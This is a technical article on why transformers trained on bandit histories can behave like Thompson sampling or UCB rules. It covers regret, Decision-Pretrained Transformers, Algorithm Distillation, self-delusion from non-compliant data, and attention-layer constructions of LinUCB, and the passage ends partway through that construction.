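# Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds in pre-trained transformers: the Bayesian argument and its limits

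## The claim, and the bandit theory it rests on

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are classical methods for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Both sometimes choose an option that looks worse than the current favourite, because the favourite may look good only through luck. Statisticians and computer scientists designed these methods by hand and proved how well they perform.

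A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn similar behaviour from training. Researchers train it on many small decision problems, freeze its weights, and then give it a new problem, with a running record of its own choices and their payoffs as input. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that a transformer trained roughly this way explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although it was trained only to predict the best action in each problem.

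The usual theoretical explanation is Bayesian. For certain kinds of training, the ideal result is a model that carries out Thompson sampling or a UCB rule, and the collection of training problems serves as the prior. This explanation combines several claims, and separating them requires some bandit theory.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest of these decision problems is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and does not know which one pays best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has $K$ actions, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round the player picks one arm and receives a random reward, whose distribution depends on the arm and never changes. The player does not learn what the other arms would have paid. The original application was medical trials, where the arms are treatments, each round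 brings a new patient, and the doctor observes only how that patient fares on the chosen treatment. A *task* is one bandit with particular, unknown reward probabilities, and the *history* is the record of actions and rewards so far.

The standard yardstick is regret, the reward that the player loses by not playing the best arm in every round. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means, and $a_t$ for the arm played in round $t$. Then

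$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

A player who permanently settles on an inferior arm loses the same amount every round, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ (linear regret). If the player finds the best arm and mostly sticks to it, regret grows more slowly than $T$ and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret in this sense is defined for a single task. Bayesian regret is its average over tasks drawn from a known distribution, the prior. A regret bound that holds for every task also bounds Bayesian regret. The reverse isn't true, because the average can be low even if the player does terribly on a rare kind of task. This matters for trained transformers because their prior is the distribution from which the trainer drew the training tasks.

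### Why the best-looking arm is not enough

A greedy player estimates each arm's mean reward from the history and plays the arm with the highest estimate. But its estimates improve only for the arms it plays. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) describe the classic failure in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. The player tries every arm once, and the best arm happens to give a reward of 0 while another arm gives 1. The best arm's average is then 0 and the other arm's average always stays above 0, so the player never returns to the best arm.

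Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, ran ten thousand simulations of a similar problem, with three arms that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their greedy player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm. If it begins with the worst arm and gets two successes, that arm's estimate rises and eventually settles near 0.7, while the estimates for the two better arms stay at 0.5 because the player never tries them. Over a thousand rounds, the average loss per round vanished for Thompson sampling but not for the greedy player.

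For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues characterize exactly when greedy play fails. A greedy player can get trapped by what they call a decoy, which is another task the player considers possible, whose best arm is inferior in the true task but has the same mean reward in both. Playing that arm therefore never produces evidence against the decoy. If a decoy exists, a greedy player that starts by trying each arm once has a positive probability of then playing the decoy's best arm forever, so expected regret grows linearly. If none exists, regret grows only logarithmically. The probability of getting stuck can be very small, so even linear regret may not be large at any practical horizon. But decoys are common, and greedy play fails on almost all linear bandits, for instance. The main exceptions are problems in which each round brings a new context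 (a description of the current user, say) and the contexts vary enough to provide the needed exploration.

### UCB, Thompson sampling and LinUCB

UCB rules fix the problem with optimism. Suppose the player has tried arm $a$ a total of $n_t(a)$ times by round $t$, with average reward $\bar\mu_t(a)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality puts the true mean within $\sqrt{2\log T / n_t(a)}$ of that average with very high probability. The rule UCB1 tries each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the largest value of

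$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}}.$$

An arm can rank highest because it has given high rewards or because the player has hardly tried it, and either is a decent reason to play it.

Slivkins gives a short proof that this works. If all the confidence intervals hold, the arm that the rule plays has an upper bound at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least $\mu^*$. The played arm's upper bound exceeds its true mean by at most twice the bonus, so the arm's gap $\Delta$, the distance between its mean and $\mu^*$, is also at most twice the bonus. Because the bonus shrinks each time the arm is played, an arm with gap $\Delta$ is played at most on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ times and adds at most on the order of $\log T/\Delta$ to the regret. Summing over the arms gives regret that is logarithmic in $T$ for any fixed task. A bound that does not depend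 on the gaps is $O(\sqrt{KT\log T})$, which is close to the best possible because no algorithm can beat order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every task. Fixed exploration schedules, such as trying all arms equally at the start and then committing to one, only achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and uses randomness where UCB uses a bonus. The player starts from a prior over tasks, updates it on the history $H$ by Bayes' rule, and plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one:

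$$\Pr(a_t = a \mid H) = \Pr(a^* = a \mid H),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm of the unknown task. An equivalent procedure is easier to run: draw one complete set of mean rewards from the posterior, and play the arm that is best in that draw. When rewards are 0 or 1, beta distributions make the update trivial. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts each arm at Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution; a success then adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second.

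An example from Russo and colleagues shows how the rules differ. Two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes. A third has had five trials and two successes. Greedy plays the first arm. Thompson sampling plays the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it almost never plays the second arm but still explores the third, whose success rate is uncertain. UCB1 with a horizon of 10,000 rounds adds a bonus of about 0.14 to each of the first two arms and about 1.9 to the third, so it plays the third.

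The two rules have nearly the same guarantees. Given the history, the arm that Thompson sampling plays and the best arm have the same probability distribution, so on average their upper confidence bounds are equal. Slivkins uses this to apply the UCB argument to Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling never computes a confidence bound, and obtains Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, up to smaller logarithmic factors. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the arms' mean rewards have independent uniform priors, essentially the same rate holds on every individual task, even if the task was not drawn from that prior. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses both rules as baselines, gives the same pair of rates for each.

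UCB1 treats every arm as a separate mystery, which is wasteful if the arms resemble each other. LinUCB is the version for linear rewards. Each action is a vector $a$ with $d$ components, and its mean reward is the inner product $\langle a, w^*\rangle$ with an unknown vector $w^*$. In the form that Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, study, the player first estimates $w^*$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

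$$\hat w_t = \arg\min_w \sum_{j<t} \big(r_j - \langle a_j, w\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

It then plays the available action with the highest score

$$\langle a, \hat w_t\rangle + \alpha\sqrt{a^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j<t} a_j a_j^\top\Big)^{-1} a}.$$

The square root is the width term, which is large for actions that point in directions the history has barely covered. Its weight is $\alpha$, which is of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. If the actions are perpendicular unit vectors, the width of an action played $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. Multiplied by $\alpha$, this is essentially the ordinary UCB bonus. Regret is of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, which depends on the dimension but not on the number of actions. Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior on $w^*$ uses the same ridge regression and has almost the same rate.

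### A two-armed example

We can test the later arguments on a small problem with two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability that B gives 1 is 0.8 in 40% of tasks and 0.2 in the other 60%.

Before any trial, B's expected reward is $0.4\times0.8 + 0.6\times0.2 = 0.44$. This is less than 0.5, so a greedy player who knows the prior picks A. Playing A gives no information about B, so the estimate stays at 0.44 and the player picks A forever. A task with a bad B is a decoy for a task with a good B. Slivkins proves that, with two arms, the probability that a Bayesian greedy player never tries the second is at least the difference between their prior means. Here that bound is 0.06, but the true probability is 1. In the 40% of tasks where B is good, the player loses 0.3 per round, so Bayesian regret is $0.12\,T$.

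Thompson sampling plays B in the first round with probability 0.4, the prior probability that B is the better arm. After that, the probability changes only when B is played. Each success multiplies the odds that B is good by four and each failure divides them by four, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the odds are $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 4^{\,s-f}$. One success raises the probability of playing B to 0.73, one failure lowers it to 0.14, and two failures lower it to 0.04.

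A UCB rule tries B first. A's payoff is known and needs no bonus, while B could be worth as much as 0.8.

In the first round, greedy has the lowest average regret of the three, at 0.12, against 0.144 for Thompson sampling and 0.18 for the UCB rule. Exploring raises regret slightly early on but yields information that greedy play never gets.

### Learning from the history with fixed weights

In the classical setting a person programs the rule, whereas in *meta-learning* training produces it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns the way through one maze if it is trained only in that maze, but learns how to explore a new maze if it is trained on many. When the tasks involve actions and rewards, this is called meta-reinforcement learning. Learning then happens at two speeds. During training, the weights change slowly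 over many tasks. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, so whatever the system learns about the task at hand must be held in its memory or its input.

A transformer takes the history as input, and adapting to the history without changing the weights is called *in-context learning*. A run on a new task starts with an empty history. The model computes a probability for each action, and the surrounding program samples an action. The environment returns a reward, and the program appends the action and reward to the history and runs the model again. No step in this loop resembles an explicit Bayesian update.

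Ortega and colleagues explain why the outcome can still be Bayesian. When a model predicts sequences from randomly chosen sources and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, the Bayesian mixture achieves the best possible score. This mixture weights each source's prediction by the source's posterior probability. The trainer never has to write down a posterior, because sampling tasks and then data from them builds it into the training set. Work on decisions applies this idea to actions, using labels that are either a task's best action (the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues) or the next move of an existing learning algorithm (Algorithm Distillation). Training directly on reward instead aims at the Bayes-optimal policy, which in general is neither Thompson sampling nor UCB.

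### Four claims in one

The claim that "transformers do Thompson sampling in context" can mean four different things, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the rest. Anyone training such a model has to make sure all four hold, and a reader judging a paper needs to check which of them it supports.

One claim, about capacity, is that some setting of the weights makes a transformer compute the algorithm, at least approximately. Lin and colleagues prove this for LinUCB and for Thompson sampling on linear bandits. It is hardly in doubt in the two-armed example, where the model only needs to subtract B's failures from B's successes and turn the difference into a probability. For harder problems, the practitioner has to give the model enough layers and a long enough input. Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

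A separate claim is that the algorithm is the ideal result of training, meaning that it would minimise the loss given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Whether this is true depends on the labels and on how the trainer collected the histories, not on any particular feature of transformers. For example, a model trained to copy the greedy player above would ideally choose A first with certainty, however large the network.

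Real training must also produce the predicted behaviour with finite data and an imperfect optimiser. The guarantees of Lin and colleagues apply to the weights that exactly maximise the likelihood of the training data, and gradient descent may stop at other weights. The two-armed problem is small enough to check directly, by giving the model an empty history, a history with one success of B and a history with one failure of B, and seeing whether it plays B with probability 0.4, 0.73 and 0.14 respectively. A regret curve is a much weaker check, because UCB and Thompson sampling have nearly the same regret rates, so low regret does not show which one the model is using.

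Last, the model has to keep behaving this way on new tasks. Lee and colleagues name three things that can differ between training and use: the states the model reaches, the tasks it meets, and the histories, which it now generates itself. Suppose B is good in only 5% of the new tasks. A model that learned the old prior perfectly will still open with B 40% of the time, which is correct Thompson sampling for the training tasks but not for the new ones. If a greedy player collected the training histories, none of them contains a trial of B, so the model's first try of B produces a history unlike any in its training data.

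## Choosing the training labels

Supervised methods of this kind pair each training history with a label, the action that the model should predict. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically maximise the log-likelihood of that action. This is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy loss. The methods differ in where the label comes from, which largely determines whether the ideal result is Thompson sampling, a UCB rule or something worse than either.

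### The ideal output is the label's distribution

Take one history $H$ that occurs many times in the training set. Different tasks can produce the same history, so its label may vary. Let $p(a\mid H)$ be the share of these cases in which the label is $a$, and let $q(a\mid H)$ be the probability that the model gives to $a$. The model's average loss on this history is

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid H)\log q(a\mid H) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a\mid H)\log p(a\mid H) \;+\; \sum_a p(a\mid H)\log\frac{p(a\mid H)}{q(a\mid H)}.$$

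The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels, which the model does not affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise. A perfectly flexible model can minimise the loss on each history separately, so its ideal output is the conditional distribution of the label given the history. The loss does not constrain the model's output on histories that never occur in training.

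Suppose, in the two-armed example, that the training set contains eleven histories with a single success on B, and that eight of them have the label B. A model that gives B a probability of 8/11 has an average loss of 0.59. If it gives B a probability of 0.99, the average loss rises to 1.26, because it gives A a probability of only 0.01 and three of the histories have that label. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels.

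Lin and colleagues turn this into a general recipe. Nature draws a task $\tau$ from the task distribution, a data-collecting algorithm plays it for $T$ rounds, and a teacher supplies a label for each round. The teacher may know the task, and it may also know the later part of the history. Write $H_t$ for the history after $t$ rounds, and $\pi_E$ for the teacher's action probabilities. The ideal model then plays

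$$\bar\pi(a\mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(a\mid H_T,\tau)\,\big|\,H_{t-1}\big].$$

Under this formula, the model averages the teacher's choices over all the information available to the teacher but not to the model. The rest of this section applies the formula to different teachers.

### Optimal actions as labels

Lee and colleagues train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on the best-informed labels possible. The trainer draws a task, lets some data-collecting algorithm play it, and labels every stage of the history with the task's best arm. This is easy in a simulation, where the trainer knows the mean rewards. The basic bandit experiment in the paper used five arms, with mean rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The model trained on 100,000 samples, with histories of up to 500 rounds.

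Because the label is the best arm $a^*$, the ideal output is $\Pr(a^*=a\mid H)$, the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best given the history $H$. Thompson sampling plays each arm with exactly this probability. A model can therefore explore without being explicitly trained to do so. Early in a task, the history leaves it uncertain which arm is best, so sampling from the model's output leads to trying different arms.

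The sampling step is essential. In the two-armed example, the ideal DPT starts with a probability of 0.6 on A, and a program that always took the most probable action would play A forever, like the greedy player. Lee and colleagues take the most probable action when they give the model a fixed dataset and ask for a single good decision, but they sample when the model has to learn from its own trials.

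There is a gap in this argument. The posterior in the training set depends on how the data-collecting algorithm chose its actions, while a Thompson sampler computes its posterior from its own play. The main theorem of Lee and colleagues shows that the two agree under three assumptions:

- **Exact fit:** for every history, the model's output equals the conditional distribution of the label.
- **Full support:** the training distribution covers every history that can arise in use, so that these conditional distributions are well defined.
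- **Compliance:** given the history so far, the data-collecting algorithm's next action is independent of the task.

Under these assumptions, the model's action sequences in any given task have the same probability distribution as those of a Thompson sampler whose prior is the task distribution.

The proof is short for bandits. Write $p(\tau)$ for the prior, $\pi_0$ for the data-collecting algorithm and $p_\tau(r\mid a)$ for the reward distribution of arm $a$ in task $\tau$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a task among all training examples with history $H_t$:

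$$\Pr(\tau\mid H_t)\;\propto\; p(\tau)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\pi_0(a_j\mid H_{j-1},\tau)\;p_\tau(r_j\mid a_j).$$

Under compliance, $\pi_0(a_j\mid H_{j-1},\tau)$ is the same for every task. It multiplies all the candidates equally and disappears when we normalise, which leaves

$$\Pr(\tau\mid H_t)\;\propto\; p(\tau)\prod_{j=1}^{t}p_\tau(r_j\mid a_j).$$

This is the Thompson sampler's posterior, because its actions also depend only on the history. After any history, the ideal model's output for arm $a$ and the Thompson sampler's probability of choosing $a$ both equal the total posterior probability of the tasks in which $a$ is the best arm. Both start with an empty history, and in a given task the reward depends only on the arm chosen. By induction over rounds, every complete history has the same probability under both, so their regret has the same distribution.

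Problems with states need a change to the training. Posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and follows that task's best policy until the episode ends. An ordinary DPT samples afresh at every step, so it may head for one possible goal and then turn towards another. For the proof, Lee and colleagues train the model with an extra input, a list of states with the optimal action in each. In use, the model's own actions from the current episode fill this list, which keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier ones. Lee and colleagues describe the ordinary DPT as a convenient approximation to this version. The two versions coincide in a bandit, because each episode lasts one step.

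### Why poor data collectors are good enough

We can check the cancellation by counting labels in 1,000 training tasks from the two-armed example, where B is good in 400 and bad in 600. The data-collecting algorithm tries B once in each task, which produces 320 successes and 80 failures in the good tasks, and 120 successes and 480 failures in the bad tasks. Of the 440 histories with a success, 320 have the label B, a share of 0.727. Of the 560 histories with a failure, 80 have the label B, a share of 0.143. These shares, and the share of 0.4 for an empty history, are the probabilities with which Thompson sampling chooses B.

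If the algorithm tosses a coin and tries A instead in half of the tasks, all four counts halve on average and the two shares stay the same. The other 500 histories contain only a trial of A, which carries no information. Of these, 200 have the label B, so the ideal output is still 0.4, and the model learns to give it.

Lee and colleagues prove the general result that any two compliant data-collecting algorithms with the same support lead to the same ideal model. A random player's data therefore leads to the same ideal model as a Thompson sampler's, although the choice affects how much data training needs. The collector can't leave out an action altogether, as the greedy player does with B.

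A model can therefore perform much better than the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used tasks with ten arms whose mean rewards all depended linearly on the same two hidden numbers. A version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated collected the data. The trained model clearly beat this algorithm and nearly matched LinUCB, which had access to the arms' features. In their theory, the ideal model has the same regret rate as LinUCB, up to logarithmic factors. The improvement comes from the labels and the task distribution. Across many tasks, when one arm gives a high reward, similar arms are more likely to be the best, and the model must use this pattern to predict the label well.

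### Histories from players who know too much

Compliance fails if the data collector knows something about the task that isn't in the history. The factor $\pi_0(a_j\mid H_{j-1},\tau)$ then stays in the posterior, and the collector's choice of an arm is itself evidence that the arm is good.

Suppose the collector in the two-armed example knows the task and plays the better arm with probability 0.9 in every round. Each play of B then multiplies the odds that B is good by nine, and each play of A divides them by nine, in addition to the effect of the reward. After one failure on B the odds are $\tfrac23\times9\times\tfrac14=1.5$, so the ideal model's probability of playing B rises from 0.4 to 0.6, when it should fall to 0.143.

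This is sound reasoning about the training data, in which a well-informed player chose B. It fails when the model is in use, because the model then chooses B without that player's information. If the model plays A first, its probability of playing B drops from 0.4 to 0.07, and a second A lowers it to 0.008, although A's fixed payoff gives no information about B. In about 55% of runs this model never tries B, however good B is. It can also get stuck on a bad B, because each play of B raises the odds of playing B again at least 2.25-fold, even if that play fails. More training data would only bring the model closer to this behaviour.

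Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse this failure, which they call self-delusion, in *Shaking the foundations*. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model of the expert's behaviour doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the training data the opened box always contained the prize, so once the model has chosen, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. The model should treat its own action as a causal intervention, which reveals nothing about the hidden state that the expert knew. This means leaving the action's probability out of Bayes' rule, which compliance achieves in the DPT proof.

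Ortega and colleagues give a bandit example with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own plays as evidence of which arm is best, each play multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by six, while a missing reward divides them by only three, so an unrewarded play still doubles the odds. In three runs of twenty rounds for each way of updating, two runs settled on a wrong arm when actions were treated as evidence, while all three ended up mostly on the best arm when actions were treated as interventions. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling of the odds explains why a model can settle on a wrong arm.

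As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts during training. The model's own action goes into the history, and the expert then reveals the action it would have taken, which serves as the label. In ordinary demonstrations, the expert both fills the history and supplies the labels. Here the expert, who has hidden knowledge, only supplies the labels, and the model fills the history without that knowledge. A DPT with compliant histories separates the two roles in the same way, except that some other uninformed algorithm can choose the actions in the history.

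The remedy needs a teacher that can label histories it did not produce. This is easy in a simulated bandit. But if the trainer has only recordings of experts who knew more than the recordings show, Ortega and colleagues argue that such training is impossible without further assumptions about what the experts knew. They leave this as an open problem. They also point out that the problem shrinks when observations quickly reveal the task, because the expert then knows little that the observations have not shown.

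Lee and colleagues produced a version of this effect on purpose. They trained a second DPT on histories in which a varying fraction of the actions, from none to all, came from an expert who always played the best arm. They gave both models fixed histories and asked them to choose an arm. The original DPT still resembled Thompson sampling, but the second resembled a lower-confidence-bound rule, which subtracts the uncertainty bonus that UCB adds and so prefers arms with many trials. That preference makes sense if an expert chose some of the trials, because an arm that appears often is then probably the best one.

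On test histories with the same bias, the new model did better than the original, so non-compliant data is not always a mistake. Such data suits a model that will read records left by partly expert players and make one decision. It is dangerous for a model that starts with no history and has to explore, because exploring requires trying unfamiliar arms and this training favours familiar ones. Lee and colleagues tested the new model only on fixed histories. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar limitation in models that learn to imitate the behaviour in their input. These models need expert demonstrations at test time and cannot work from their own poor attempts.

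### Copying the teacher's next action

Some teachers use no information beyond what the model receives, so there is nothing to average over and the formula of Lin and colleagues gives the teacher's own policy. The main example is Algorithm Distillation (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*). This method runs a learning algorithm on many tasks, saves the complete histories, and trains a transformer to predict each action from what came before, so the same algorithm collects the data and supplies the labels.

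If the teacher follows a UCB rule, the ideal model trained on its actions does too. In this derivation, the prior only determines which histories the model is trained on, and training favours optimism about uncertain arms only because the teacher was optimistic. The Bayesian argument explains why training on best actions gives Thompson sampling, but it provides no similar explanation for UCB.

Training a transformer to copy a Thompson sampler also gives Thompson sampling, but with the teacher's prior in place of the task distribution. Consider a teacher for the two-armed example that knows A's payoff and starts from a uniform prior on B's success rate. It plays B with probability 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after one success and 0.25 after one failure. An ideal copy plays B with the same probabilities, even though they do not match the actual task distribution. Training on best-action labels instead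 would replace the teacher's prior with the task distribution.

Lin and colleagues tried both kinds of label on bandits with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1. They trained one transformer on UCB's own actions, and its regret curve coincided with UCB's. They trained another on best-action labels, using histories drawn in equal parts from a random player and a Thompson sampler, and its curve followed Thompson sampling's. Over the 200 rounds, well-tuned UCB had noticeably lower regret than Thompson sampling, so the curves help to tell the two apart in this setting. They also show that best-action labels, though more interesting theoretically, can lead to higher regret than UCB's actions.

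Laskin and colleagues also used UCB as the teacher in a bandit experiment with ten arms and 100 rounds. The high rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The distilled model handled this switch better than one trained directly on reward. This fits the idea that UCB labels contain no preference for odd-numbered arms, because the teacher had none. With best-action labels, the ideal model would have learned that preference as part of its prior.

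In the same experiment, a model trained only on expert histories did badly on both the familiar and the switched tasks. Laskin and colleagues suspect that such methods fail because their data contains no learning for the model to copy. Self-delusion predicts the same failure. If an expert plays the best arm in every round, its first action reveals which arm is best, so a perfect imitator picks an arm and then repeats it regardless of the reward.

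Algorithm Distillation reproduces the teacher's behavior only if the model's input includes everything the teacher's choices depended on. This is hard to achieve when the teacher is a neural network that learns by changing its weights, because those weights depend on its whole training run. Laskin and colleagues therefore give the transformer histories that span many episodes. If an excerpt is too short to show the teacher's progress, the ideal model averages the teacher's behavior over all the stages of learning the teacher might have reached.

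The trainer can also exploit this by changing the label. When Lee and colleagues ran Algorithm Distillation for comparison, they used the action the teacher took many episodes later as the label, instead of its next action. Of the gaps they tried on a navigation task (10, 50 and 100 episodes), the longest worked best. The cross-entropy argument still applies, but the model now predicts what a more experienced teacher would do, so it can improve faster than the teacher did.

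### Mixing teachers

Trainers often combine data from several sources, and the effect depends on how they do it. Lin and colleagues' formula covers the possible cases.

Suppose the trainer tosses a coin to choose which of two teachers provides each label, and neither teacher influences the history. The ideal model then mixes the teachers' action probabilities in fixed proportions. In the two-armed example, with an even mixture of best-action labels and UCB labels, the ideal model chooses B first with probability $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$.

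More often, each history comes from one teacher that plays it from beginning to end, with its own actions as labels. The weights then change as the history grows. If a share $w_k$ of the histories comes from teacher $k$, whose action probabilities are $\pi_k$, the ideal model plays

$$q(a\mid H_t)=\sum_k \Pr(k\mid H_t)\,\pi_k(a\mid H_t),\qquad \Pr(k\mid H_t)\propto w_k\prod_{j=1}^{t}\pi_k(a_j\mid H_{j-1}).$$

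The model infers from the actions which teacher it is imitating. Suppose half of the histories in the example come from a UCB player and half from the greedy player. The ideal model opens with A or B with equal probability. If it opens with A, only the greedy player could have produced that history, so the model plays A forever. It behaves as if it had picked one teacher at random at the start and imitated it for the whole run. Half of its runs therefore have the greedy player's linear regret, and the UCB player's data does not improve them.

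If the trainer had labelled the same histories with the best arm, the ideal model would be a Thompson sampler. Both players are compliant, and a hidden choice between them is harmless if it is independent of the task. Mixing data collectors therefore causes no problem with best-action labels, but a model trained on next-action labels also imitates the weaker collectors. If one of the teachers knows the task and others don't, next-action training also brings back self-delusion, because evidence about which teacher is acting is then evidence about the task.

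### Estimating the best action

Outside simulations, the trainer may have to estimate the best action from the recorded history. Lin and colleagues call this approximate DPT. The teacher then has access to the complete history $H_T$, including rounds after the point where the model has to predict.

The ideal label in this case is a random draw from $\Pr(a^*\mid H_T)$, the posterior given the whole record. Averaging this posterior over the possible continuations of a shorter history gives the posterior for the shorter history, so a model trained on such draws would again be an exact Thompson sampler. Proposition 7 of Lin and colleagues covers labels that come close to this. If the average KL divergence between the label's distribution and that posterior is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, the trained model's total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most

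$$c\,\sqrt{\mathcal R}\;T^2\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\text{terms for finite data and limited model capacity}\big).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal R \ge 1$ is the distribution ratio, which measures how much a Thompson sampler's histories differ from those in the training set.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1, total rewards over $T$ rounds can't differ by more than $2T$, so, constants aside, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/T^2$, or 1 in 40,000 for 200 rounds. The proposition shows that small errors in the labels cause only a bounded error in behaviour, but the bound is too loose to be useful for labels of ordinary quality.

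An easy mistake is to label each history with the most probable best arm instead of a random draw. Suppose each record in the two-armed example contains exactly one trial of B. The label is then B if the trial succeeded and A if it failed. Since 44% of first trials succeed, the ideal model opens with B with probability 0.44, which is nearly right. But the labels leave out the uncertainty that remains after the trial, so the model stops exploring too soon. It plays B with certainty after one success and never plays it again after one failure.

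Longer records reduce the problem, because after many trials of B the best guess is almost always correct. This works only if the data collector makes those trials. If a greedy player collected the data, the best guess is always A, and the model learns never to try B. The collector's skill therefore matters when the labels are estimates, although it cancels out when they are exact.

Imperfect labels barely reduced performance in one test by Lee and colleagues. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a separate agent on each of 80 navigation tasks. They then used the agents' learned actions as labels and their past experience as histories. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on exact labels. Random histories with the same labels gave slightly worse results in some settings. An excerpt from a PPO agent's experience isn't strictly compliant,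 since the agent also learned from episodes that the excerpt leaves out. The result suggests that moderate violations can be harmless, at least in tasks where reaching the goal once reveals its location.

### Preferences instead of rewards

The cross-entropy argument doesn't require the history to contain rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces each reward with a comparison that records which of two actions, or which of two whole attempts, was better. One of its methods, DP²T, keeps the best action as the label. The ideal output is then the probability that each action is best given the comparisons. Sampling from these probabilities would be a form of Thompson sampling if the training data were compliant, but some of the data comes from a player that takes the optimal action with a fixed probability, which violates that condition.

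Another of their methods, ICPO, drops the best-action labels and trains the model to give the preferred action of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. In the derivation of this loss, an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated advantage, so even ideal training would not produce a posterior over best actions.

With a comparison for every step, ICPO did about as well as DP²T on a navigation task, though a standard DPT with rewards and exact labels did best overall. ICPO beat both on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. Dong and colleagues suggest that single best-action labels are less informative in continuous control. Their models worked from at most three recorded attempts or comparisons and did not have to gather their own data. The results therefore show that a model can identify a task from preferences, but not that it would explore well.

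## Building the two algorithms from attention layers

The cross-entropy argument assumes a model that can represent any rule, but a real transformer has a fixed number of layers, each limited in the arithmetic it can do. The capacity proofs of Lin and colleagues show that this is enough for LinUCB and Thompson sampling on linear bandits. The proofs specify the weights directly, without training, so that attention heads and simple nonlinear units carry out each algorithm.

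### Tokens and layers

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and the construction uses two for each round. At the start of round $t$, token $2t-1$ lists the $K$ available actions, each a vector with $d$ components. After the player has acted, token $2t$ records the chosen action and its reward. Every token also contains its position $i$, in the form $(i, i^2, 1)$, $K$ blank entries for the actions' final scores, and a longer blank block for scratch memory.

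Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every token $h_i$ by multiplying it by fixed matrices, and the layer then updates

$$h_i \;\leftarrow\; h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i}\sigma\big(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle\big)\,v_j .$$

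The function $\sigma(x)=\max(x,0)$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most language models use softmax here instead. The MLP works on each token separately, adding $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i)$ to it.

The sum includes only positions up to $i$, so the result at token $2t-1$ depends on the first $t-1$ rounds and the current list of actions. One pass over a recorded history therefore produces the action probabilities for every round, so training on whole histories takes little compute.

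### One gradient step per layer

Most of the work in LinUCB goes into the ridge estimate of the unknown vector $w^*$. The textbook formula inverts a matrix, which a layer cannot do directly. The construction uses gradient descent instead, starting from $w=0$ and repeatedly moving $w$ in the direction that reduces the ridge loss fastest. Lin and colleagues first divide the loss by $2(2t-1)$, which does not change its minimum. One step with step size $\eta$ is then

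$$w \;\leftarrow\; w-\frac{\eta}{2t-1}\Big[\sum_{j<t}\big(\langle a_j,w\rangle-r_j\big)a_j+\lambda w\Big].$$

Token $2t-1$ stores the current $w$ in its scratch memory, and three heads perform the update. The first head uses $(w,1)$ as its query and $(a_j,-r_j)$ as the key for each past round $j$. Their inner product is the residual $\langle a_j,w\rangle-r_j$, the amount by which $w$ overpredicts that round's reward. The value is $-\eta a_j$, so the head makes the correction the formula requires, but only for positive residuals, because ReLU sets negative ones to zero. The second head reverses the signs of the query and the value to correct for negative residuals. The outputs of these two heads add up to the full correction because $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)=x$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU.

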